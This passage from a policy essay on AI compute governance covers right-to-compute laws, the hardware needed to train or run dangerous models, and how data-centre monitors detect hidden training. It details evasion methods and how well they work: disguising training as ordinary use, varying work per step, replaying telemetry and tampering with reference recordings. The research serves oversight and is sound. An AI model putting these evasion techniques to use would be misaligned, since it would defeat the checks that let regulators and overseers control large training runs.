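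He asks what a ban would mean once an American start-up had improved a forbidden model, or a European company had begun hosting the result. He also recalls that the US government considered bans when strong encryption spread in the 1990s and when Bitcoin did around 2021, but banned neither outright. He would rather prosecute people who use false credentials or steal trade secrets, and let government agencies decline to buy products they distrust. The comparison with encryption is only partly reassuring, because a coded message can't kill anyone by itself, and encryption does far more to protect its users than to help them harm others.

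Schnapper-Casteras also accepts restrictions on "prohibited entities' access to advanced chips and large-scale computing". Such restrictions apply before anyone has done harm, so they are not rules about conduct in the ordinary sense. His position is compatible with export controls and much of the case for monitoring data centres, but it conflicts with bans on downloading a model, and even more with locks on everyone's computer.

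Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a broader argument for stronger defences in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, much as electricity did. They contrast two policies, nonproliferation and resilience. Nonproliferation limits who can obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls, licences for developers or bans on open weights. Resilience prepares society to suffer less damage and recover sooner, whoever has the technology. They prefer resilience because, they argue, the knowledge needed to build AI models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so nonproliferation would need ever more intrusive enforcement. They also argue that nonproliferation would concentrate AI in a few companies, whose failures would then affect everyone.

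Some opponents of controlling general-purpose computers want to put most defences close to where the harm would occur. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to detect whether it is for an advertisement or a fraud, but an email filter can examine the sender, and a browser can warn about any link in the message. The same reasoning supports repairing software before criminals exploit it and checking orders for synthetic DNA.

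The argument depends on AI advancing slowly enough for defenders to keep up. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect much faster progress. Both sides agreed that a sufficiently strong form of AI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with supporters of control is therefore about timing.

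### When punishment comes too late

Punishment can't undo a pandemic or deter someone who expects to die in one. Such people are central to Bostrom's argument, and they are a serious problem for any policy that relies on punishment. Police can use criminal law to intervene before any harm is done, since US law already makes it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose. But they have to learn of the preparations in time, and someone working alone on an offline computer leaves few signs for them to notice.

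This objection mostly doesn't apply to resilience, because a repaired flaw or a refused DNA order stops attackers whether or not they fear prison. But resilience takes time. If a new model can find 1,000 flaws in the software that hospitals use, the hospitals have to repair nearly all of them, because an attacker needs only one. Hosted-only access can provide some of that time, as it did when Anthropic gave security teams Claude Mythos Preview before releasing a similar model to the public. The danger of irreversible harm is therefore a good reason for a narrow control, and one that supporters of resilience could accept without giving up their main argument.

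It is a weaker reason for licensed devices, because replacing the world's unlocked computers would take five years or more at the rates assumed earlier, and defenders could use that time to repair software and make DNA screening compulsory. Device locks would be justified only by a danger that these defences couldn't meet in that time and that would still exist when the last old computer wore out. Such a danger is possible, but supporters of device locks have to identify it.

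### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators want to give opponents of control legal grounds to challenge it. Montana became the first state to do so on 16 April 2025, when its governor signed a bill sponsored by state senator Daniel Zolnikov (Lee and Castro, 2025, *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations*). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers practically all computing technology, including hardware, software, networks and cryptography. Any state or local government restriction on people's ability to own or use this technology for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

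This resembles strict scrutiny, the test that American courts apply to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Its examples include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and controlling nuisances from data centres. The list is open-ended, so preventing a catastrophe would surely qualify. A Montana agency that wanted to put licence checks on every laptop would then have to show that no milder measure would work, which is the last of the five premises in the argument for universal control. Identity checks on customers who rent thousands of chips would be much easier to justify. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) is a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators, including one on the right to compute.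 Its *Communications and Technology* describes a New Hampshire bill similar to Montana's act as moving the burden of proof from the citizen to the government.

The act protects only "lawful purposes", so the state could argue that once it has banned a program, running it is no longer lawful and the protection disappears. A court would probably resist a reading that made the act pointless, but the wording permits the argument. The act is also an ordinary statute, which a later legislature can amend or repeal.

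Montana's Right to Compute Act adds one duty, which applies when an AI system that makes or heavily influences "consequential" decisions controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility. Whoever deploys the system must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard. A plan written under federal requirements is enough. Digital Policy Alert's *Right to Compute Act SB 212 was introduced to the Montana Senate* reports that the bill as introduced also required a yearly review and a way to shut the AI down and return control to people. Legislators removed both requirements before passing the bill. Lee and Castro nevertheless describe a duty to let human operators take over, and the Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) lists both removed requirements as law.

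Few states have followed. New Hampshire came closest. A proposed constitutional amendment there, which would have been harder to repeal than Montana's statute, had failed by late April 2026, according to the Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026). ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* noted that a second measure, HB 1124, would make New Hampshire the second state with such a law. But legislators sent the bill for further study, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) recorded in June that it had not become law.

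An Idaho bill that applied only to AI did not get out of committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. Ohio's bill had received four committee hearings by March 2026, and South Carolina's was in committee, the Mackinac Center reports. Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) mentions another bill in Virginia. Arizona passed a much narrower law in 2025 that stops cities and counties from regulating the lawful use of computing power in a home, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' summary of HB 2342.

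Supporters see these laws as a defence against needing government permission to innovate. Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, which campaigns against state laws that override local ones, told Route Fifty that a person's right to compute ends where the government has legitimate reasons to regulate, such as protecting children or elderly victims of scams. Other critics say large technology companies would gain most. Montana's definition of computing resources does not distinguish between a laptop and a data centre, so a company with 50,000 chips can invoke the act as readily as a hobbyist can.

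### What a state law can do against a federal one

Montana's act would not block the Sanders-Casar bill or the November export rule. It binds only state and local government and expressly does not override federal law. It couldn't do so anyway, because the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. If Congress required licence checks in every new computer, manufacturers would have to include them in machines sold in Montana.

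For now, federal policy mostly aligns with the right-to-compute movement. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome", according to Babwah Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). States had still enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by 1 July. Right-to-compute laws matter most against state AI laws like these and against city ordinances.

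A state could still make a federal ban harder to enforce by refusing to let its police look for forbidden software or unlicensed computers. The legal basis is *Printz v. United States* (1997), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make local sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers. Such a refusal would hardly affect a law aimed at a few large data centres, which federal inspectors can visit themselves. But it would seriously hinder a search for old computers in millions of homes, because most American police officers work for state and local governments.

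## How much hardware dangerous software needs

The argument for controlling every capable computer applies only if dangerous software can run on hardware that many people own. How much hardware it needs depends on whether someone is training a new frontier model, adapting a released one or just running one.

### Training, adapting and running

The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the computing used for the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, but labels the figure speculative. Its estimate for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in January 2026, is 5.8 × 10^24.

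Developers adapt a finished model by training its weights a little further on new material. In January 2025 a team from Stanford University and three other institutions did this to a 32-billion-weight Alibaba model, using 1,000 worked solutions to difficult problems. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. According to Epoch AI, the original model scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the adapted one scored about 60%.

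The draft treaty would allow at most 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. At the rate assumed earlier, 16 H100s do about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year.

| Task | Operations | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 2,500 years |
| Training Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 29 years |
| Training a finished 70-billion-weight model on another 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^19 | 2 hours |
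| Writing a 500-token reply with that model | 7 × 10^13 | Seconds |

A 16-chip limit seriously hinders training a new model but barely hinders adapting or running an existing one. Someone with a small cluster depends on model weights that larger organisations publish or fail to protect.

### How soon downloadable models catch up

Most of the measurements come from Epoch and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Each estimates when the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, were about as good as a given open-weight model. AISI published its comparison as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

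| Tester and date | Open-weight models | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | The best available, on average | General ability | 3 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including hacking and mathematics | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January, on average | General ability | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
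| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro is only about two months behind the American leaders. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some unpublished ones, on which V4 Pro did much worse. On one of these, a programming test, it scored 44%, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A developer can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer estimates are probably more accurate for unfamiliar work.

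AISI used 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, and gave each model five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best models released four months before it. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole computer networks, where GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. In these attacks, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than another seven-month-old model that wasn't among the best at hacking even when it was new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such exercises. It also warns that none of its findings can be extended to other abilities, so the four-month lag in hacking can't be used to estimate how far behind the same models are in biology.

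These lags also understate the newest closed models' lead. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that GLM-5.2's score of 51 on another index matched that of a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

The larger Kimi K3 shows a similar gap in hacking. In one network exercise, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the leading American models completed 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The agencies also gave it 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. It never used one to gain full control of the program, while the best models did so with about 20. But it completed the entire network attack in one of ten attempts, against a network with weak security and nobody defending it.

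A model well behind the leaders can still do damage. On 29 October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users, so the model could identify each flaw from its fix. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, but many real attackers work this way.

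### What one gaming card can run

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best had been 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch used four general tests to compare the best models with those of up to about 40 billion weights, which fit in the card's memory when compressed. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion weights, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December. By August, OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 85%.

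This figure is the most important one for anyone considering licensed devices, and it is out of date. The publications listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* included no newer estimate as of the end of October 2026. The four tests use exam questions and people's ratings of chatbot replies, and don't cover long attacks or laboratory planning. Epoch also cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer.

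Running such a model at home is cheap because somebody else has paid for a very large training run. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 family on 36 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training the 32-billion-weight version, which fits on a gaming card, took about 7 × 10^24 operations. That would take 16 H100s about 35 years. Epoch found that training data per active weight in open-weight models tripled each year from 2022 to 2025. Developers now choose smaller models and train them on far more text than would give the best result for the training budget, because smaller models cost less to run.

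Although a good model can run on a home computer, making one may still require a large data centre. Control over large data centres could therefore still limit the supply of new small models.

### Fitting a trillion weights on a few chips

Larger models need more memory. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion weights. At four bits (half a byte) per weight, they take up 525 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so seven of them can hold the weights and have 35 gigabytes left for the text the model is working on. Someone with 16 H100s could run two copies.

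Kimi K3 is too big for that cluster. TechInformed reports that it has 2.8 trillion weights. At four bits each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, which requires 18 H100s. But the treaty sets its limit in H100-equivalents, which measure speed, not memory. Nvidia's H200 is about as fast as the H100 and has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them hold 2,256 gigabytes and could run Kimi K3 comfortably. A regulator who wanted to limit which models people can run, rather than which they can train, would have to count memory as well.

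A model that fits on a small cluster may still run too slowly for some purposes. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens for one network attack, and an attacker's machine would use most of them to reprocess earlier steps. At 1,000 tokens a second, a small cluster would take about 28 hours to make one attempt that used them all. A patient criminal with one target could wait that long, but attacking 10,000 organisations in one day would take at least 10,000 such clusters, which data-centre monitoring could detect. A small cluster is therefore a threat mainly when the danger depends on one good answer rather than on many copies working at once.

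Running costs are falling too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Part of this fall comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, so it doesn't measure how fast the number of chips needed is falling.

### How fast the training requirement falls

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations, through better network designs, better data and better use of the training that follows the main run. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, collects estimates of this algorithmic progress that range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction in the computing needed each year. Epoch AI estimates a reduction of about six-fold.

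Much of the disagreement is about what to count. The figure of 3 comes from research on how well models predict text after their main training run, using data from 2012 to 2023. It leaves out later training, such as practice at solving problems step by step, which has produced many of the recent gains. The figure of 60 includes it. That figure comes from finding the least computing power any model needed to reach each of several test scores, and measuring how fast that amount fell between 2023 and 2025. Averaging the same data differently gives 16.

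Comparisons like this depend heavily on which models are chosen. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index in August 2025, after training that Epoch speculatively estimates took 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with an eleventh as much training computation. At that rate, the computation needed would fall about 170-fold in a year, but it would be a mistake to plan on this because OpenAI may have used far more than it needed for that score, and Moonshot could learn from the answers of existing models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made a set of direct comparisons and found reductions of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but it describes the method as quite unreliable.

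A small cluster might not get the full benefit of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 to a new network design, the transformer, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Both help large training runs more than small ones. If that is right, some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas is a result of companies training bigger models each year, and somebody limited to 16 chips would see slower progress than the headline rates suggest. The finding relies on extrapolating from smaller experiments and does not cover the years since 2023.

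### When 16 chips would be enough

Suppose a dangerous ability now takes 10^25 operations to train. Sixteen H100s running for a year supply 2 × 10^23, a fiftieth of that. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the same sixteen chips could train the ability in a year-long run after log 50 / log r years. The table also shows the delay for a single H100, and for an ability that now needs a training run the size of Grok 4's.

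| Yearly fall in computing needed | 10^25 today, on 16 H100s | 10^25 today, on one H100 | 5 × 10^26 today, on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.6 years | 6.1 years | 7.1 years |
| 6 times | 2.2 years | 3.7 years | 4.4 years |
| 10 times | 1.7 years | 2.9 years | 3.4 years |
| 60 times | 1 year | 1.6 years | 1.9 years |

These are the dates when someone could start. The training itself would take another year.

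A legal limit on training would become outdated sooner. Training an ability that takes 10^25 operations today would fall below the treaty's 10^24 ban threshold after about 2.1 years if the operations needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, 1.3 years if by a factor of 6, or 7 months if by a factor of 60. *The Closing Window* points out that regulators would have to keep lowering the limit.

The calculation leaves out several obstacles. A small group would need good training data, including material that leading developers pay experts to write. It would also need people who know how to train a model, and chips for the failed experiments that come before a successful run. Each of these obstacles would push the dates back. But the calculation also assumes that the group starts from nothing. If the group starts from an open-weight model that already has most of the ability, it needs far less than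 10^25 operations and might already have enough chips.

The biggest unknown is whether progress would continue under a ban. The published rates come from years in which thousands of researchers had access to ever larger clusters, and the draft treaty would stop both the large runs and the research. Some of the catching up may also depend on copying better models. The Decoder notes that Kimi K3's hacking results fit the accusation that Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model. If nobody trained stronger models to copy, progress on small clusters would probably slow, but it wouldn't stop, because researchers could still study the models already in circulation.

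### Training runs spread over many sites

A training run can be split between buildings. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its leading model of 2023, across several of its own data centres, connected by fast private links. Groups that pool computers over the ordinary internet have worked on a much smaller scale.

In 2024 the company Prime Intellect coordinated the training of INTELLECT-1 on computers in five countries. The model has 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 operations. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, is among the largest publicly documented runs of this kind. It has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is eight times as many as INTELLECT-1, but about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4 and a twentieth of the Sanders-Casar threshold.

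Training Covenant-72B took more than twice as many operations as 16 H100s can do in a year, so the 16-chip calculation is not an upper bound on what people without a large data centre can train. But distributed training is still a long way from producing a frontier model, and the frontier is still advancing.

### What narrow control would buy

New abilities still appear first in very large facilities. The record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months, or more than tripled each year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A company that owns such a facility can use every improvement in training methods available to a small cluster, and on far more chips. Supporters of narrow control claim that defenders can use the strongest models first, even if small clusters eventually reach today's abilities.

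How much time this gives defenders depends on whether companies keep publishing model weights. If they do, defenders have roughly four to eight months before anyone with a rack of chips can run an equivalent model, and perhaps a year before one fits on a gaming card. AISI describes this gap as a window for preparation. A few months is enough time to patch a browser but far too little to replace a power grid's control systems.

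If the weights stayed on their developers' servers and nobody stole them, an attacker would have to train a model. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 10 a year, the table gives 1.7 to 3.6 years, plus the year of training, before an attacker has an ability that needs 10^25 operations today. Hosted-only access and data-centre monitoring are therefore much stronger together than alone. If the computation needed falls by a factor of 60 a year, most of this advantage disappears.

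A head start is probably more useful against software flaws than against pathogens, because a model that can find a flaw can also help fix it.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

The most useful missing measurement is how well the best model that fits on a single gaming card, with its refusals removed, does on the hacking and biology tasks given to frontier models. It is also one of the easiest to make, and testers could repeat it every few months. AISI already keeps a fixed set of tasks for comparisons over time, but its published results on open-weight models are for ones much too large for a home computer. The tests should stay secret, because DeepSeek V4 Pro looked much better on public ones, and testers should record how long each attempt takes on the card.

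To measure progress in training, a new team each year could train the best model it can with a fixed budget of 10^23 operations, using the methods of the day. At $2 per chip-hour, each final run would cost about $140,000. Each team would train one model using answers from stronger models and another without them. The difference would show how much of the catching up depends on copying stronger models, and so how much of it might continue under a ban. Repeating the same methods at 10^22 and 10^24 operations would test whether small clusters benefit less from them.

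These results matter for device controls because replacing unlocked computers would take five years or more. If the computing needed falls threefold each year, a single H100 could train a model with abilities that now take 10^25 operations in about six years, so a government could wait a year for better evidence and still replace the computers in time. If it falls sixfold each year, the government has less than four years, which is already too little time unless it also slows the research or finds a defence that doesn't depend on locking computers.

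## What a monitor can learn about a program

A data-centre monitor has to tell prohibited jobs from permitted ones, and how well it can do that depends on what it can observe. For example, a start-up might rent 2,000 H100s for 30 days and tell the compute provider that it is running a chatbot for paying customers, when it is actually training a model without the licence the law requires.

| What the monitor sees | What it can establish | What it still does not know |
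|---|---|---|
| Customer and payment records | Who is renting the chips | What the chips are doing |
| Resource records: chips, hours, power and network traffic | How much computing the job could have used, and probably whether it is training | What the model is for |
| Attested facts about the software | Whether the machine is running a program on an approved list | What that program does with the data it receives |
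| The code and data | Everything that went into the job | How the program will behave in every situation |

### Customer and resource records

Compute providers already hold a customer's name, billing address, payment details and internet addresses, according to Heim and colleagues. Customers can fake much of this. Banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on risky clients and their owners, and providers could do the same for the few customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

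Billing records are much harder to fake, because the provider creates them. The provider can use the chip-hours to calculate the most computing the start-up could have done, but not how much it did. Providers also record power use and the traffic between machines to keep their clusters working, and some record how busy each chip is. These figures narrow the estimate. For example, chips that sat idle for half the month can have done at most half of the maximum.

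A cluster's speed matters as well as the total computation used. If the start-up trained for a week with each of four providers, none would see the whole run, but each would see a cluster fast enough to complete it. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate both speed and total computation.

Providers generally can't inspect a customer's code or data, because they design their services to prevent it.

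### Telling training from other work

Training has a recognisable rhythm. When a model answers a question, the chips pass data through it in one direction. In training, they also work backwards through the model to find how each weight contributed to the error, and then update the weights. In a large training run, thousands of chips go through these steps together about once a second, pausing to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together.

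In 2024, Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that distinguished AI jobs of ten designs with 95% accuracy. Researchers had built them using data on more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster. Heim and colleagues doubted that the results would carry over to commercial data centres, which run more varied software on more varied hardware. They also thought even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

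In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested a wider range of machines. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop graphics card to the B200. Once a second they took nine readings that the chips report anyway, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the jobs that weren't training. They report that a more detailed method, which reads the chip's internal performance counters, makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long.

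About 30% of the runs were disguised training. The disguises fell into 20 families, and each test used a family the classifier had not seen before. The classifier caught fewer than 90% of the runs in five families, and only about 43% in the hardest. In the hardest family, the evader had studied the classifier and mixed short bursts of light retraining into ordinary use of a model.

These readings can catch a dishonest customer but are weak evidence against a dishonest data-centre operator, who controls the software that collects them and could replay old readings from a permitted job. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided relying on that software by clamping their own current probe to a chip's power cables. They made 930 five-second recordings on a single H200, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work.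 Their classifier distinguished between training models, running them and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

They also tried four disguises. The hardest to detect was again light retraining mixed with ordinary use, which their improved classifier caught 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. After they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power when a chip updates the weights, the classifier caught at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so our start-up would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to finish on time.

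A regulator could not easily put a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, propose a single meter on the building's supply. In their simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Of the eight disguises they tried, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step was effective. This hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre, and other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm would also set it off.

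All these methods detect training, so they can help enforce a limit on its scale. They don't reveal what a model is for. A company training a model to read X-rays and one training a banned model could have identical power use. The methods also wouldn't help against someone running a stolen model on rented chips, since that looks the same as running any other chatbot.

The signals may also reveal more than a regulator needs. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks in which researchers used physical signals to recover a model's design and weights, and others that reconstructed users' text from the way a model routed its work internally. A probe that records millions of readings a second could therefore be a security risk to the developer, and a regulator might do better to keep only the classifier's result.

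### What attestation adds

With remote attestation, the chip reports a fingerprint of the software that started on the machine. If our start-up had to prove that it was running an approved chatbot program, it could not switch to a training program without changing the fingerprint.

But the fingerprint doesn't cover the data a program loads, so an approved program could run a stolen model. Scripts raise the same problem. People write most AI software in Python, which runs through an interpreter, a program that reads and carries out other programs. The interpreter has the same fingerprint whether it is training a banned model or sorting a list of names. A useful attestation would have to cover the script, the model's weights and anything else that affects what the machine does.

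### Why reading the code is not always enough

An inspector who could read all the code and data would know far more, but there is a mathematical limit on what anyone can work out from them. Suppose a checker could read any program and always determine correctly whether it will ever launch a certain attack. Take any other program, P, and write a new program that first runs P with its outputs blocked and then launches the attack. The new program attacks if and only if P finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

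Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. No general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

The theorem still allows checkers that are right about most programs, or that sometimes answer "unsure". Virus scanners, for example, are useful even though they miss some viruses. The theorem also doesn't affect rules about measurable quantities. An operator can enforce a limit of one million chip-hours by counting the hours and stopping the job at the limit, without having to predict what the program will do or whether it would ever finish by itself.

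Approved lists avoid the problem in a different way, because a computer can compare a file with an approved copy in a fixed number of steps without working out what either does. Rice's theorem still applies when someone decides which programs to approve, but the approver can reject anything too complicated to understand.

For a language model, the number of possible prompts is a more immediate obstacle. The model uses a fixed amount of computation for each token, so each step always finishes. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different prompts of 100 tokens, and inspectors can test only a tiny fraction of them.

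An approved list can also work with power readings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of one H200 while it did permitted work, then looked for anything that differed from those recordings. The monitor needed no examples of forbidden training, and it detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary use, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

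The weak point is the reference recordings. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm level, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong. A regulator would have to make sure the operator was honest on the day of the recording. The test also used a very small model, with 168 million weights. If the false-alarm rate held for every chip, our start-up's 2,000 chips would set off about 230 false alarms an hour. However, that rate is based on a single false alarm, which is too little evidence to estimate it well.

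### When almost every alarm is false

False alarms become a serious problem when violations are rare, as with the filters on hosted models. Suppose a group of data centres runs 1,000,000 jobs a month, of which 20 are prohibited, and a detector catches 99% of the prohibited jobs but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would raise about 10,020 alarms a month, of which only about 20, or 0.2%, would be real. If each alarm took two hours to investigate, the data centres would need about 125 full-time investigators, who would spend nearly all their time on innocent customers.

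The result changes if the operator first excludes every job that uses too few chips to break the rule. In the second row of the table, 500 jobs are large enough to screen, including all 20 prohibited ones. In the third row, half the prohibited jobs are too small to be among those 500.

| Jobs screened | Prohibited jobs among them | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
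| 1,000,000 | 20 | 19.8 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 500 | 20 | 19.8 | 4.8 | 80% |
| 500 | 10 | 9.9 | 4.9 | 67% |

With 25 alarms a month, investigators could talk to every customer involved. The improvement comes entirely from the chip count, since the detector is the same in every row. A less accurate detector would still be useful. At the error rates Rahman and Tajdari measured, screening all the jobs would produce more than 30,000 false alarms. Screening only the 500 large ones would produce about 15, and 57% of the alarms from those large jobs would be real.

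Heim and colleagues recommend a similar process. The provider lists the chip configurations that could train a frontier model and looks closely only at customers who use them. It asks those customers what they are doing, checks their answers with a classifier, and follows up on doubtful cases. This suits rules about large training runs but misses dangerous jobs that fit on a few chips. Lowering the chip threshold to catch those jobs would bring back most of the false alarms.

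### Checking claims without seeing the code

A developer could also prove specific facts about its work while keeping the rest secret. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory for inspectors to retrieve later. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including the data and the weights at various stages. Inspectors would pick chips at random and ask the developer which declared run each snapshot came from. They could then repeat a short stretch of that run to see whether it gave nearly the same weights.

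Random checks work well against large runs because those runs use many chips. If a secret run used 1,000 of a company's 10,000 chips and left a snapshot on each, inspectors who examined 50 chips at random would have about a 0.5% chance of missing it. But the scheme requires chips that save snapshots reliably and inspectors who know where all the chips are. Repeating part of a run also exposes the developer's data to whoever repeats it. Heim and colleagues note that another 2023 method for verifying training data has the same drawback.

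Confidential computing could reduce this exposure. The developer and the regulator would agree on a small auditing program and run it next to the model in a protected part of the chip. The program might test the model or count the training operations. The chip would sign the result, and the regulator would learn that the model passed a test without receiving the model. Nvidia's H100 and many Intel and AMD server processors have the necessary hardware, and cloud companies rent it out. Tests on the H100 have generally found that confidential computing slows large language models by less than 10%.

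So far, customers have mainly used confidential computing to keep their data from the cloud provider. Heim and colleagues said in 2024 that nobody had fully validated it in commercial use as a way to prove compliance. Without such proofs, confidential computing makes monitoring harder, because the provider can't inspect the code even with good reason.

Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust the chip. The developer's computer produces a short certificate proving that a particular program, run on secret data, gave a particular result. Anyone can check the certificate quickly without seeing the data. But making one is extremely slow. zkLLM, a research system published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-weight model. The pass itself normally takes less than a second. If proving our start-up's training run took 1,000 times as much computing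 as the run itself, the start-up's 2,000 chips would need more than 80 years to produce the proof.

| Method | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Providers already keep them |
| Classifying jobs from a chip's own readings | Research tests on nine chip models |
| Probe on a chip's power cables | Laboratory tests on a single chip |
| Meter on a building's power supply | Simulations |
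| Confidential computing | On sale to protect customers' data, but largely untried as proof of compliance |
| Weight snapshots | Proposed |
| Cryptographic proofs | Demonstrated for single passes through a model, and far too slow for frontier training |

### The supercomputer safeguards

The conditions the United States attached to supercomputer exports are the closest precedent for supervising what people run on a computer. The machines could forecast the weather or help to design nuclear weapons. According to Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998), the US government negotiated a Supercomputer Safeguard Plan in 1984 with Japan, the only other country that could make supercomputers.

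India was an early test. In December 1986, after a year of deadlock, the US and India tentatively agreed on safeguards for a $15 million supercomputer that India wanted for monsoon prediction, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. India's weather-forecasting centre, NCMRWF, dedicated its Cray X-MP/14 in March 1989. The machine stayed under direct US security until 1994, according to Martin and Raghuram in *Fray over Cray*. A press report reposted in *delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021) says that Indian aeronautical engineers could not get access to it, which Cray officials cited as evidence that the safeguards worked.

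The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)* sets out what a buyer had to promise. It is a late version, from the 2000s, and earlier plans may have differed. The buyer had to keep the computer in a secure building and use it only for purposes the US government had approved. Its security staff had to:

- arrange round-the-clock monitoring;
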